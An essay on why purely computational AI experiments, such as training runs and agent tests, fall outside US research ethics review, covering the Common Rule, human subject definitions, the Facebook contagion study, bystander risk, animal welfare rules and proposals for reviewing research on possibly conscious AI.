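# Why purely computational experiments fall outside research ethics review

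## How research ethics review works and what sets it in motion

In research ethics review, a committee examines a study before it begins and can approve, change or stop it. The best-known such committee in the United States is the institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects. IRBs work under the Common Rule, a federal regulation first published in 1991 and substantially revised in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Separate committees oversee experiments on animals and work with recombinant DNA, and further rules cover dangerous pathogens. Each kind of review has a trigger, a feature of the study that makes review compulsory. A study that consists of running software usually has no trigger, even when it could harm people outside the laboratory.

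Suppose that a psychologist at a state university, with a grant from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), wants to give 200 fourteen-year-olds a ten-minute questionnaire about how often they drink alcohol. She may not hand it out until an IRB has approved it. If she surveyed adults and kept no record of who they were, the study would be exempt, but HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) does not extend that exemption to surveys of children.

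The other study, which is real, is xAI's training of Grok 4, a language model the company released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the training cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about what 31 average wind turbines generate in a year. These figures are uncertain because they rest largely on xAI's vague public statements about its computing. No research ethics rule required a committee to review the work before it began.

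### Training runs and agent experiments

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The weights are useless at first. The training software gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the network's output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of data. Later stages often use tasks instead of examples. For instance, the model attempts a programming problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well.

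Before the final training run, which produces a named model, companies try out ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and roughly 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of a company's research computing therefore goes into work that outsiders seldom hear about.

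In an agent experiment, researchers study what a finished or half-finished model does when it can act. They connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and give it a goal. The model selects an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model selects the next one. This can go on for hundreds of steps without anyone approving each one. *SREGym* (2026), for example, tests agents on realistic failures of the kind engineers repair to keep online services running. Many agent experiments take place in a closed test environment, a copy of a computer system with no outside connection. Others use live networks, where an email the agent sends reaches someone's inbox.

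### The questions that decide whether a committee sees a study

A study needs review by an ethics committee if a rule binds the institution, the activity counts as research, and the study contains a trigger. If any of these conditions isn't met, the study can go ahead without a committee.

Whether federal ethics rules apply to human subjects research usually depends on who funds it. The Common Rule covers such research when a federal agency that has adopted the rule conducts, supports or otherwise regulates it. AmeriCorps (2024), the federal agency for national service, adopted the rule only in November 2024. A university that takes an adopting agency's money for human subjects research gives a written assurance that it will comply. Many institutions apply the rule to all their human subjects research, whoever pays for it, according to *Lesson 2* of an online course from the government's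 Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP).

A company that funds its own research has usually given no such assurance, and the leading AI companies have large budgets. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some privately funded research is still covered, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own human subjects rules for studies of the medical products it regulates.

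These rules are American law, and other countries' rules differ. The Common Rule does not override foreign protections, and when American-funded research takes place abroad, an agency head may accept local procedures that protect subjects at least as well as the Rule does. China's ethics review covers some AI research that involves no human subjects.

The second question is whether the activity counts as research, which depends on its purpose. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge. OHRP adds that publication does not settle the question, because much published information comes from activities outside the definition and some research is never published. A company could argue that a final training run is not research because its purpose is to make a product. That argument is weaker for the smaller experiments that precede the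 run, because their purpose is to find out which methods work. The answer usually makes little difference in practice, since most of this work involves nothing that would trigger review.

Under the Common Rule, research triggers ethics review when it involves a human subject, which is roughly a living person about whom a researcher gathers information, either through direct contact or from private records that identify them. Even then, one of eight exemptions may apply. Researchers do not normally make these judgments alone, since most institutions want them to send the proposal to the institution's research protection office, which decides whether the study is exempt.

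### Three kinds of trigger

Ethics review of the drinking survey has a subject-based trigger, meaning that it depends on who or what the researchers experiment on. Without the teenagers, the IRB would have nothing to review.

A material-based trigger depends on the substance, organism or technique used. A laboratory that splices a gene from a dangerous virus into a bacterium may need approval from its institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews recombinant DNA work, even though the experiment involves no human or animal subjects.

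A risk-based trigger depends on the harm a study could cause, regardless of its subjects or materials. A White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk biology moves in this direction. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), it replaces oversight built around a limited list of pathogens with oversight centered on the potential consequences of the research. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarizes the seven outcomes that the policy uses to define one category of dangerous work. An experiment that would make a virus more transmissible falls into this category. The policy bars federal support for such work, which is a harsher consequence than review. The trigger is only partly risk-based, however, because the test of harm applies only to biological agents.

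Training a model on public text involves no research subjects and no regulated organisms. Ethics review could cover it only if the review were triggered by risk, including risks outside biology.

### What a committee may weigh and what it may stop

An IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and it can later suspend or end its approval. Federally supported research that needs IRB approval cannot start until the institution has certified that approval. Studies that go before the full board are generally reviewed again at least once a year.

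The board asks whether the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects, and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to those subjects and the importance of the knowledge. It also checks consent, privacy and the fair selection of subjects. But HHS instructs boards not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The board reviewing the drinking survey may ask whether a child's answers could reach her parents, but not whether the findings might inspire a bad law.

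*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a separate review process at Stanford University, cites this instruction to explain why many IRBs decline to examine the social harms of AI research. The instruction is only part of the explanation, because it limits what a board may weigh when reviewing a study, and a study with no human subject never comes before a board. *ESR* also notes that IRBs such as Stanford's do not regard a study as human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm and not human behavior.

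One provision of the Common Rule covers bystanders, people who bear risk from a study without being its subjects. It requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others". The provision helps bystanders only if the study already falls under the rule, and only after the problem has been discovered.

Other controls can affect the same work at other times. FDA approval of a medical device determines whether a company may sell it, not whether an experiment may begin. Liability applies after an injury, when a court may order whoever caused it to pay. Peer review normally happens after the work is finished. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about IRB approval. *SREGym* marks this question "N/A" on the ground that the paper involves no human subjects.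 A referee who disagreed could object to publication, but the agents would already have run. Bernstein and colleagues criticize conference requirements in general for taking effect after researchers have chosen their data, models and evaluation methods.

### Where a purely computational experiment begins and ends

A purely computational experiment, or *in silico* experiment (after the silicon in computer chips), is a study carried out entirely by running software, with no wet-laboratory work and no recruited participants. A simulation of colliding galaxies clearly fits this definition, but AI research is harder to classify because it involves people and physical objects at several points.

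Data about people are the most common difficulty. A researcher who never meets anyone can still be doing human subjects research if she uses private records that identify living individuals. Training a model on hospital notes with the patients' names attached may therefore need review, while the same computation on the same notes without names does not. Publicly available information has an exemption, which matters for models trained on text from the web. The Congressional Research Service lists as an open issue whether the Common Rule gives enough protection when researchers use identifiable private information to develop AI. It also reports a concern that AI is making it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. The Common Rule requires agencies to reexamine what "identifiable" means at least every four years, so the meaning could change even if the regulation's text does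 not.

Raters, the people who judge a model's answers, often for pay, take part in a study but are not necessarily its subjects. OHRP gives the example of an investigator who interviews mothers of newborns. If she asks only about the babies, the babies are the human subjects, but if she asks what the mothers think of their babies' behavior, the mothers are. By the same reasoning, a rater who marks an answer as correct or incorrect supplies information about the model, while one who reports whether the answer changed her political views supplies information about herself. Researchers sometimes decide such cases themselves. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how well AI agents plan experiments, two unpaid labmates assessed model outputs, and the researchers considered formal ethics review unnecessary. That is probably right under the "about whom" test, but the study had human participants,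 so it was not purely computational in the strict sense.

Agents on live networks are another unclear case. The researchers recruit nobody, but the agent may write to strangers, post on a forum or alter a shared file. If the researchers record only whether the agent completed its task, their data concern the agent, and the strangers look like bystanders. If the researchers also analyze the replies, the strangers begin to look like subjects, although the definition of "interaction" refers to contact between investigator and subject and does not mention software acting on the investigator's behalf.

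The last difficulty is timing, because somebody may later build a protein or virus that a model designed on a computer. In the passages quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the July 2026 policy on high-risk biology treats "purely computational (i.e., in silico) research" separately, but applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous biological agent as a result of such research. The same design can therefore come under the policy later, once there is a plan to make it in a laboratory.

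## The rule on human subjects

The difficulties with hospital notes, paid raters and agents on live networks all come from the definition of a human subject. Congress and the federal agencies developed this definition in response to abuses in medicine, where the person at risk was nearly always the person under study.

### From Nuremberg to the Common Rule

In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted a group of German doctors and officials, many of them for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Its judgment listed ten conditions for experimenting on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is voluntary consent. Another, in the text reproduced by Teachers College, Columbia University, is that an experiment should "yield fruitful results for the good of society". The Code made everyone who ran an experiment personally responsible for ensuring that the subject's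 consent was sound, a duty they could not delegate. It did not provide for a review committee.

In the United States, ethics review committees began as a funder's requirement. From 1966, the Public Health Service required institutions that took its grants to have colleagues review a researcher's plans for human subjects. The policy also covered social and behavioral research. In a December 1966 memorandum quoted by the National Academies, the Surgeon General wrote that much of this research carried no personal risk, and that the concerns were voluntary participation, confidentiality and "protection of the subject from misuse of the findings".

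From 1932 to 1972, the Public Health Service ran the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which its doctors followed about 400 Black men in rural Alabama to observe the course of the untreated disease. The men received free examinations, but according to Missouri Western, nobody told them that they had syphilis or were in a study, and the researchers withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. Fordham University's *IRB History* traces the National Research Act of 1974 to the public disclosure of the study in 1972.

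The Act made review boards a condition of federal health research grants and set up a National Commission to work out the principles behind them. Congress also asked the Commission to separate research from "the accepted and routine practice of medicine", as the law and bioethics scholar Michelle Meyer recounts in *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020), because only research was to face special rules. Review therefore still depends on an activity's purpose, not its danger. A surgeon does not have to go to an IRB before trying an unusual and risky technique on a patient who needs it, while a psychologist may need approval for a questionnaire.

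The Commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Boards apply them through consent, the weighing of risks and benefits, and the fair selection of subjects. The report recognized that research can also put families and society at risk, but it gave special weight to the immediate subject. According to HPU's *History of the IRB*, HHS and the FDA revised their regulations in 1981 in response to the Commission's work. In 1991, 15 other agencies joined HHS in adopting identical basic rules, which is why they are called the Common Rule (AmeriCorps, 2022).

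The 2017 revision is usually called the 2018 Requirements, after the year it was first due to take effect. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* explains that institutions were not ready and the general compliance date was moved to January 2019. The revision expanded the exemptions, including those for existing data, but the rule still applies only to research with human subjects.

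### What counts as research, and who counts as a subject

HHS's definition of research expressly covers development, testing and evaluation, as long as the work is systematic and aims at generalizable knowledge. OHRP describes systematic work as methodical, probably with a hypothesis and a plan for collecting and analyzing data, and most AI experiments have both.

"Generalizable" leaves more room for argument. A developer might say that data collected only to train or check an algorithm serve a product, not general knowledge. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), an outside committee that advises HHS on these rules, accepted this argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) only if the developer will use the algorithm on the original dataset and nowhere else. The committee compared an algorithm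 meant for other people, or for data not yet collected, to a new diagnostic test and wanted the same oversight for both. By that reasoning, most model training is research, since developers rarely build a model to use only on its own training data.

Four activities do not count as research under the rule, even when they are systematic: journalism, history and similar work about particular individuals; public health surveillance; data collection for criminal justice; and authorized operations in support of national security. Each agency decides which of its operations belong in the last category, so some military and intelligence work with AI may be outside the rule whether or not it involves human subjects.

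A human subject must be a living individual, so research that uses only records of dead people has no human subjects. The investigator must also obtain information about that individual in one of two ways. The first is intervention or interaction. Intervention covers physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and manipulations of a person's environment for research purposes. Interaction covers communication and other contact between investigator and subject.

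The other way is to obtain, use, study, analyze or generate identifiable private information. Information is private if it concerns behavior that people reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if they supplied it for a specific purpose and reasonably expect it to stay confidential, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. The 2018 Requirements added the word "generate". SACHRP approved because combining several datasets may make it possible to identify people whom no single dataset identifies. A model that infers a named customer's illness from her purchases might generate private information, even though the data did not include her medical record.

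Four exemptions matter most for existing data. The rule exempts research on identifiable information if:

- the information is publicly available;
- the investigator records it without identifiers, does not contact the subjects and does not try to re-identify them;
- the investigator's use of it already falls under HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health information; or
- a federal agency does the research, or has it done, with data the government collected for other purposes, under federal privacy statutes.

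SACHRP thought that the first two could cover much AI research, and that researchers were "taking advantage of research exemptions that were not developed for this purpose". It concluded that much AI research complies with the rule without necessarily protecting the people whose data it uses.

### Three small studies

Suppose a university researcher with an HHS grant asks 300 adults to talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then rate their mood. The adults are human subjects because she communicates with them and arranges what they experience to learn about them. Her study may still be exempt as a "benign behavioral intervention", a category for brief, harmless and painless tasks that consenting adults are unlikely to find offensive, such as playing an online game, one of HHS's examples. If she tells the volunteers that the chatbot is a person, the exemption applies only if they agreed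 beforehand that she might mislead them. If the chatbot offers therapy to people with severe depression, she can hardly assume it is harmless and would probably need full approval.

A second researcher trains a model to predict heart failure from identifiable medical records. The patients are human subjects even though he never meets them, because he uses private information that identifies them. His study might be exempt if he records the data without identifiers or if HIPAA already governs his use of the records. If he receives only records that he cannot link to anyone, the Common Rule does not apply.

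A study that uses only de-identified data may still need review by an institutional review board (IRB), because the FDA's separate rules don't distinguish between identifiable and de-identified data. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) explains this in *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, whose title uses the federal government's current term for AI. A study that applies machine learning to human data to find people likely to develop a disease needs review even if every record is de-identified, and the requirement begins at the training stage. This is an exception to the usual treatment of computational work, because the model's medical purpose can make review necessary even when the researcher recruits nobody and only runs software.

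A third researcher scores a finished model on 1,000 mathematics problems. She obtains no information about a living person, so the Common Rule does not apply and she needs no exemption from it. The rule would also not apply if she tested whether the model can break into computer systems. That test could be far more dangerous, but it still involves no human subjects.

### Whose photograph is it about?

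A developer who trains a face-recognition system on photographs from websites usually has no interest in any particular person, so it is unclear whether the photographs are "about" the people in them, as the definition of a human subject requires. SACHRP addressed this question twice in 2022. In the version it approved in July, which HHS also publishes, SACHRP said that people should count as human subjects if AI research uses their identifiable private information.

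In the October version, SACHRP discussed the photographs and declined to treat "about whom" as a separate test for such information. It believed the drafters had not intended one, and that requiring a ruling in every case would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions. In practice this probably leads to the same result as the July advice, although the October text no longer states that result outright.

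OHRP's own training course gives more weight to the phrase "about whom," which determines which of the mothers and newborns in its example are the subjects. The two positions are compatible if the phrase serves mainly to separate informants from subjects in an interview. That distinction seldom matters for a medical record or a photograph, because the person it identifies is usually also the person it describes.

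SACHRP is an advisory committee, so its recommendations do not change the regulation. It urged HHS to reexamine what "identifiable" means, to define public and private information more carefully, and to issue guidance on benefits and harms to groups in HHS-funded AI research. OHRP held a workshop on human research with AI in 2024. On a newer page, NIH tells researchers to describe any use of AI in their study plans and explains when AI software may count as a medical device. This guidance helps with studies that have human subjects or human data, but it changes nothing for the benchmark researcher.

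### The funding limit and the Facebook study

A study with hundreds of thousands of human subjects can avoid federal review, depending on who pays for it. Facebook altered the News Feed, its stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 users during one week in January 2012. The results, published in 2014, caused an outcry. Meyer's *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment* describes in detail the study and the rules that might have covered it.

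The researchers ran two experiments, each with a control group, and each of the four groups had about 155,000 users. In one experiment, software hid some of the posts that contained a positive word. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. The other experiment did the same to posts with a negative word. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the opposite happened when the software hid negative posts. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations.

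The researchers called this emotional contagion, meaning that moods had spread between users. Meyer doubts that the data show it. People may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different, so a change in words is weak evidence of a change in mood.

Meyer assumes that the study was human subjects research, since Facebook manipulated its users' environment to test a theory about social networks. But Facebook conducted and funded the work, and no Common Rule agency was involved. However, the study had two academic co-authors, from Cornell University and the University of California, San Francisco. Cornell had promised the government that it would review all its human subjects research, whoever paid, and the other university appeared to have a similar policy.

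Those promises applied only if the universities were "engaged" in the research. Under OHRP's guidance, an institution is engaged if its staff obtain data by intervening or interacting with subjects, obtain identifiable private information, or obtain consent. The academics had helped design the study and write the paper, while Facebook's researcher had run the experiment and analyzed the data. Meyer concluded that neither university had to review it. Reports at the time conflicted over whether Cornell's IRB had approved the study as work on an existing dataset. Meyer found that description disingenuous because the academics had helped plan the data collection.

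Meyer also argued that an IRB could have approved the study with less than full consent. The Common Rule allows this if, among other conditions, the risk is no greater than what people face in daily life, and Facebook users see altered feeds every day. One objection is that this reasoning lets companies lower the standard for research by manipulating people more often. Meyer sees some force in the objection, but she answers that Facebook could have made the same change for business reasons without asking anyone, and that the obstacles appear only when somebody tries to learn from the change and publish the result. Stricter rules for academics alone might leave the public knowing less about what companies do.

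Her 2020 article shows how much of the oversight of research without federal funding is voluntary. Historically, between 74% and 90% of institutions ticked a box on the assurance form promising to apply the federal rules to all their human subjects research. In 2011 HHS considered requiring this of every American institution that receives some federal money for such research. By 2015 it had narrowed the proposal to clinical trials, and in 2017 it dropped the proposal and announced a plan to remove the box. OHRP introduced a streamlined form in spring 2026.

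Universities that review privately funded studies under their own policies can relax the federal standard. University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations*, for example, lets the university's board adapt the federal criteria when minimal-risk research has no federal connection. States can be stricter, as Maryland is in applying the federal standards to human subjects research regardless of who funds it.

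Some companies have arranged their own ethics reviews. *There Oughta Be a Law* cites 23andMe, Microsoft and Fitbit, which sent some of their studies to outside boards, and Facebook, which created an internal process. Others, such as the news site Upworthy, had no review. Upworthy tested different headlines on its readers for years, and *The Upworthy Research Archive*, a collection of 32,487 of those experiments, notes that headline writers do not need a committee's approval. Cornell's IRB later decided that the archive project was not subject to the federal rules either, because the data described no individuals and Upworthy had run the tests alone.

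Being covered by the rule does not guarantee close supervision. According to Meyer's notes, OHRP closed 15 evaluations of institutions' compliance in 2016, but only four from 2017 to the autumn of 2019. Extending the rule to AI companies would therefore guarantee little by itself, even for their studies with human subjects.

### The clause on long-range effects

Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, boards should disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. The origin of this instruction is poorly documented. HHS's 1981 regulations already included it in almost the same words. Those regulations followed the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Report and Recommendations* (1978), which dealt specifically with review boards, so the Commission is a plausible source. But the order of events does not prove that the instruction came from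 the Commission, or show what problem the drafters had in mind. Their one example, effects on public policy, suggests that they were thinking of social research.

They might have wanted such a limit for several reasons. An economist might want to interview people on welfare about why they turn down jobs, and legislators might use her findings to cut benefits or to pay for child care. A board that could weigh these outcomes would be guessing at the decisions of people it doesn't control, and its members' politics could determine which questions scholars may study. An IRB is also a small committee with a large caseload. Its members can judge whether an interview might expose someone's secrets, but they have no special skill in predicting what a society will do with a finding. Voters and legislators can deal with bad uses of knowledge as they arise.

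Under the clause, a board may not count the damage to society from using a study's findings, though it may count the value of new knowledge to society in the study's favor. SACHRP objected to this imbalance in its advice on AI, where it considered harms to groups more important than harms to individuals. For example, an algorithm trained on past medical decisions may repeat their biases against people who were never in the dataset. SACHRP expected most IRBs to read the clause as barring them from protecting people against such harms.

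The problem also arises outside AI. SACHRP gives the example of genomic research at Arizona State University on specimens from members of the Havasupai Tribe, which raised concerns for the whole tribe as well as the donors. SACHRP noted that the regulations mostly address harms from biomedical research and are better suited to physical injury than to this kind of harm. Bernstein and colleagues' program at Stanford, which reviews risks to society separately, is partly a response to the same clause.

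The clause excludes only the effects of *applying knowledge*, however, so critics can blame it for too much. If an agent deletes a stranger's files during an experiment, the harm comes from the experiment itself, not from applying its findings. Although the clause does not prevent a board from considering that stranger, the approval criteria refer to "risks to subjects", and the stranger is not a subject. Repealing the clause would let boards consider the effects of applying findings from the studies they already review, but it would not bring the agent experiment before them or add bystanders to the criteria.

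An agency could act on the first of these problems without rewriting the rule. Under section 46.101(d), a department head may require research that the department conducts, supports or regulates to follow some or all of the policy's requirements, even if the policy would not otherwise cover it. A funder could use this power to send risky computational studies to IRBs, but the boards would have to judge them by criteria on consent, privacy and the selection of subjects, most of which would not apply.

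### Risk to people who are not subjects

Medical researchers faced the problem of bystanders before AI researchers did. A volunteer given a live virus may infect someone at home who never agreed to take part. In *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders* (2005), the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argued that research ethics had neglected such people and that reviewers should consider them. In *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned whether IRBs were the right bodies to do this.

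One explanation for why research subjects get special protection is that researchers expose them to risk for other people's benefit, and subjects must rely on researchers to tell them what the risk is. A bystander has no such relationship with the researcher. She also lives with risks from traffic, factories and her neighbors' illnesses, which society handles through public health rules and lawsuits. On this view, it would be odd to require a committee's approval for a small risk from a laboratory but not for one from a factory.

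The reply is that a bystander is in some ways worse off than a subject. She may not know the study exists, so she can't refuse or withdraw. A lawsuit helps her only after she is injured, and only if she can trace the injury to the study. The IRB already has the plan and can ask for changes before anyone is hurt.

One case in this dispute was a proposal to deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. Zika can cause severe brain damage in a fetus, and an infected volunteer might pass it on through sex or a mosquito bite. In 2017 an expert panel led by the bioethicist Seema Shah advised against such trials for the time being, partly because of the danger to people outside the trials. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues then argued in *Bystander Risk, Social Value, and Ethics of Human Research* (2018) that reviewers needed better ways to deal with bystander risk and a study's value to society.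 In *Risk to Study Nonparticipants* (2018), the philosopher Nir Eyal and colleagues focused on how institutions should reach decisions about such risks.

Federal bodies have also considered the risks research poses to third parties. OHRP held a workshop on these risks in 2021. SACHRP wrote separate recommendations, *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, and incorporated them into its advice on AI because much AI research has no human subjects.

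Medical cases are a limited guide here. A Zika trial has volunteers, so it goes before an IRB, which could also consider the risk to neighbors if its criteria allowed. An agent loose on a live network may put only bystanders at risk. Adding bystanders to the board's criteria would then make no difference unless something else had already triggered review. The risk to bystanders would itself have to trigger review, and somebody would have to decide how much risk is enough. Hausman's doubt about IRBs is also stronger for agents, because a board that knows how infections spread may have no member who can tell whether a test environment will contain an agent.

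## The rules on laboratory animals, and whether AI systems could become subjects

Research ethics review already protects some nonhuman subjects. The rules on laboratory animals developed alongside the Common Rule and, like it, apply only when research involves certain kinds of subjects. Some philosophers now see them as a model for reviewing experiments on AI systems.

### From stolen pets to animal care committees

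In 1965 a dealer who supplied animals for experiments stole a Dalmatian named Pepper in Pennsylvania, and she died in a New York hospital. American laboratories used about 60,000 dogs a year, only about 20,000 of them from breeders. Many of the others were strays that state laws required shelters to hand over. After *Life* magazine published "Concentration Camp for Dogs," Congress briefly received more letters about the subject than about civil rights or the Vietnam War.

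In August 1966, Congress passed the Laboratory Animal Welfare Act, now the Animal Welfare Act, which covered dogs, cats, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits and nonhuman primates. The Act regulated the trade in these animals and their housing, but left researchers free to decide what to do to them during an experiment.

Congress addressed the experiments themselves in 1985. An amendment to the Animal Welfare Act required research facilities to set up animal care committees, and the Health Research Extension Act required them at institutions with federal health research grants. The second law is the basis of the Public Health Service's policy on laboratory animals, according to NIH's *Notice of an Update to the OLAW Guidance Disclaimer* (2025). The Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) oversees the policy.

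The Public Health Service policy applies to institutions that receive federal money, much as the Common Rule does. The Animal Welfare Act also applies to private companies, so a drug company that pays for its own tests on rabbits still needs a committee. Congress could presumably pass a law that covers AI companies in the same way.

Before an experiment starts, the researcher tells the committee why she needs animals, why she chose that species and number, what she will do to them, and how she will control their pain. The committee includes a veterinarian and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve the plan, ask for changes, or refuse it, and can suspend work that departs from the approved plan.

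Much of the regulation of laboratory animals follows the "three Rs" that William Russell and Rex Burch set out in 1959. Replacement means using something other than an animal, such as tissue in a dish. Reduction means using fewer animals, and refinement means changing the procedure so that it hurts less. A researcher testing a treatment for tumors might screen drugs on cells first, calculate the smallest group of mice that would give a clear result, and kill the mice before the tumors become painful.

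### Which animals count

The Animal Welfare Act leaves out rats, mice and birds bred for research. If a company with no federal money tests a drug on animals bred for research, the Act requires a committee to review the work if the animals are hamsters but not if they are mice. Cost is a likely explanation for this difference, because laboratories use so many mice. The difference can't be based on evidence that hamsters feel more than mice.

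The Public Health Service policy covers "any live, vertebrate animal," including mice and fish. NIH's *Request for Information on Feasibility of Annual Reporting* (2026) asks institutions whether they could report yearly totals for all these animals, along with categories of pain and distress. Institutions currently give NIH an average daily inventory but no annual count.

Lawmakers have also extended the rules to more animals because of evidence about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In 2010 the European Union added cephalopods, such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, to a directive that otherwise covers vertebrates. The directive cites scientific evidence that these animals can experience pain and distress.

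Squid have nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to injury, according to a 2013 paper on NIH's reading list about cephalopods. Nociceptors alone don't establish suffering, since an animal can recoil by reflex. In a later experiment on the same list, the biologist Robyn Crook tested for more than a reflex by injecting octopuses with dilute acid in a chamber they had preferred. Afterward they avoided that chamber. When she numbed the injury, they came to prefer the chamber where they had received the anesthetic. The octopuses had apparently learned to connect each place with how they felt there.

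The United States has been slower to act on such findings. In 2020 the New England Anti-Vivisection Society and others petitioned the government to add cephalopods to the policy's definition of "animal." In 2023 NIH instead proposed guidance that would have had committees review cephalopod studies. Harvard's Animal Law & Policy Program objected that the guidance was voluntary and did not call for records or reports.

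Congress addressed the matter in its 2026 spending legislation, but accounts of its request differ. According to a letter from Senator Booker's office (2026), Congress encouraged NIH to expand the definition. The Physicians Committee, an advocacy group, says Congress only asked NIH to consider developing guidance.

On November 20, 2026, NIH put off its final guidance on the welfare of laboratory cephalopods until there are better standards of care. It encouraged committees to review cephalopod studies but left the decision to them, according to *NIH Holds Off on Final Welfare Guidance for Laboratory Cephalopods* (2026). NIH's animal welfare office pointed to gaps in knowledge about the needs of different species, their pain and distress, and how to kill them humanely. Workload can hardly be the main obstacle, because NIH had identified only 13 of its projects that used live cephalopods, 11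 of them active. Anyone who wants to add software to the list of subjects would face the same lack of knowledge on a larger scale.

*INSTAR* (Drinkwater, 2026), a proposed reporting standard for invertebrate research, also cites recent findings of emotional experience in insects and in decapods, the group that includes crabs. Neither the EU directive nor the American policy covers these animals. A survey conducted for the standard found that only 10% of 150 recent papers reported humane endpoints, the points at which researchers would end an experiment to spare the animal.

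### Computation as the harmless alternative

Regulators now promote computer simulation as a way to spare animals. In September the FDA (2026) issued a rule clarifying that companies may, where appropriate, use non-animal methods to test a drug's safety before they try it in people. These methods, also called "new approach methodologies" (NAMs), include computer models and human cells and tissues. On the same day, NIH announced a large program to move research beyond animals. Rise for Animals' *NIH Is Investing in NAMs, But Will Animals Be Spared?* doubts that, without better counts, anyone can tell whether animal use is falling.

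Animal review committees see computation as a harmless alternative to using animals. A researcher who replaces forty mice with a simulation has done what her committee hoped for, and she no longer needs its approval because the simulation isn't a live animal.

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that this could become a problem if the simulations were good enough. In a talk summarized in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), he described the logical endpoint as a perfect software copy of an animal, "the ideal lab animal." Because such a copy would reproduce everything about the animal, it might also feel pain.

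### Three proposals for protecting software

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) discusses software that copies the workings of a particular brain. Researchers would scan the brain in detail and build a model that behaves as the original did. No one knows whether this is possible. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* recounts Sandberg's proposal that researchers assume an emulation might have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly.

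Under this principle, an experimenter should not do anything to an emulated mouse that would be too cruel to do to a living one. But she would have some new ways to prevent pain. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulations virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the simulation. The second option might suit a study of vision, though not a study of pain.

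The principle of treating a brain emulation like the human or animal it copies is fairly easy to apply, because the rules already cover how to treat the original. A language model writes like a person but is not a copy of anyone's brain, so a committee cannot use that resemblance to decide whether to treat it like a human, a mouse or ordinary software.

In an essay republished by The Next Web (2019), the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel made the broader proposal that oversight committees, modeled on those for animal and stem-cell research, should evaluate cutting-edge AI research. Experimenters trying to build a conscious or possibly conscious system would have to justify the work to a committee that included scientists. Basl and Schwitzgebel noted that protections for people and animals had come only after serious abuses, and saw a chance to do better with AI. In Northeastern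 University's *Does artificial intelligence deserve the same ethical protections we give to animals?*, Basl said his "nightmare scenario" was that someone would hurt a machine mind without knowing it.

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that several competing institutions would probably protect emulated minds better than a single centralized one.

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, propose voluntary public commitments instead. Organizations would prioritize research that helps prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI or clarifies its risks and benefits. They would build a system that is likely to be conscious only if doing so would contribute significantly to those aims and they had effective ways to limit suffering, such as running fewer copies for less time and keeping the system away from the public.

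She should also proceed in stages, assessing each system before building a richer one and consulting outside experts about whether to go on. She should publish what she has learned but withhold details that would let careless people reproduce a conscious system. She should also admit the uncertainty in public, so she shouldn't make a chatbot insist that it could not be conscious.

Butlin and Lappas also suggest adapting the three Rs, for instance by experimenting on simpler systems. Their principles are meant for leading AI developers too, including those with no interest in consciousness. Under the principles, a company that came to believe it had accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause its work and not release the system. But the company would be judging its own product, and Butlin and Lappas concede that their measures may fail where the incentives to behave badly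 are strong. They expect legislation will probably become necessary. Conscium, a company with which Lappas is affiliated, funded Butlin's work on the principles.

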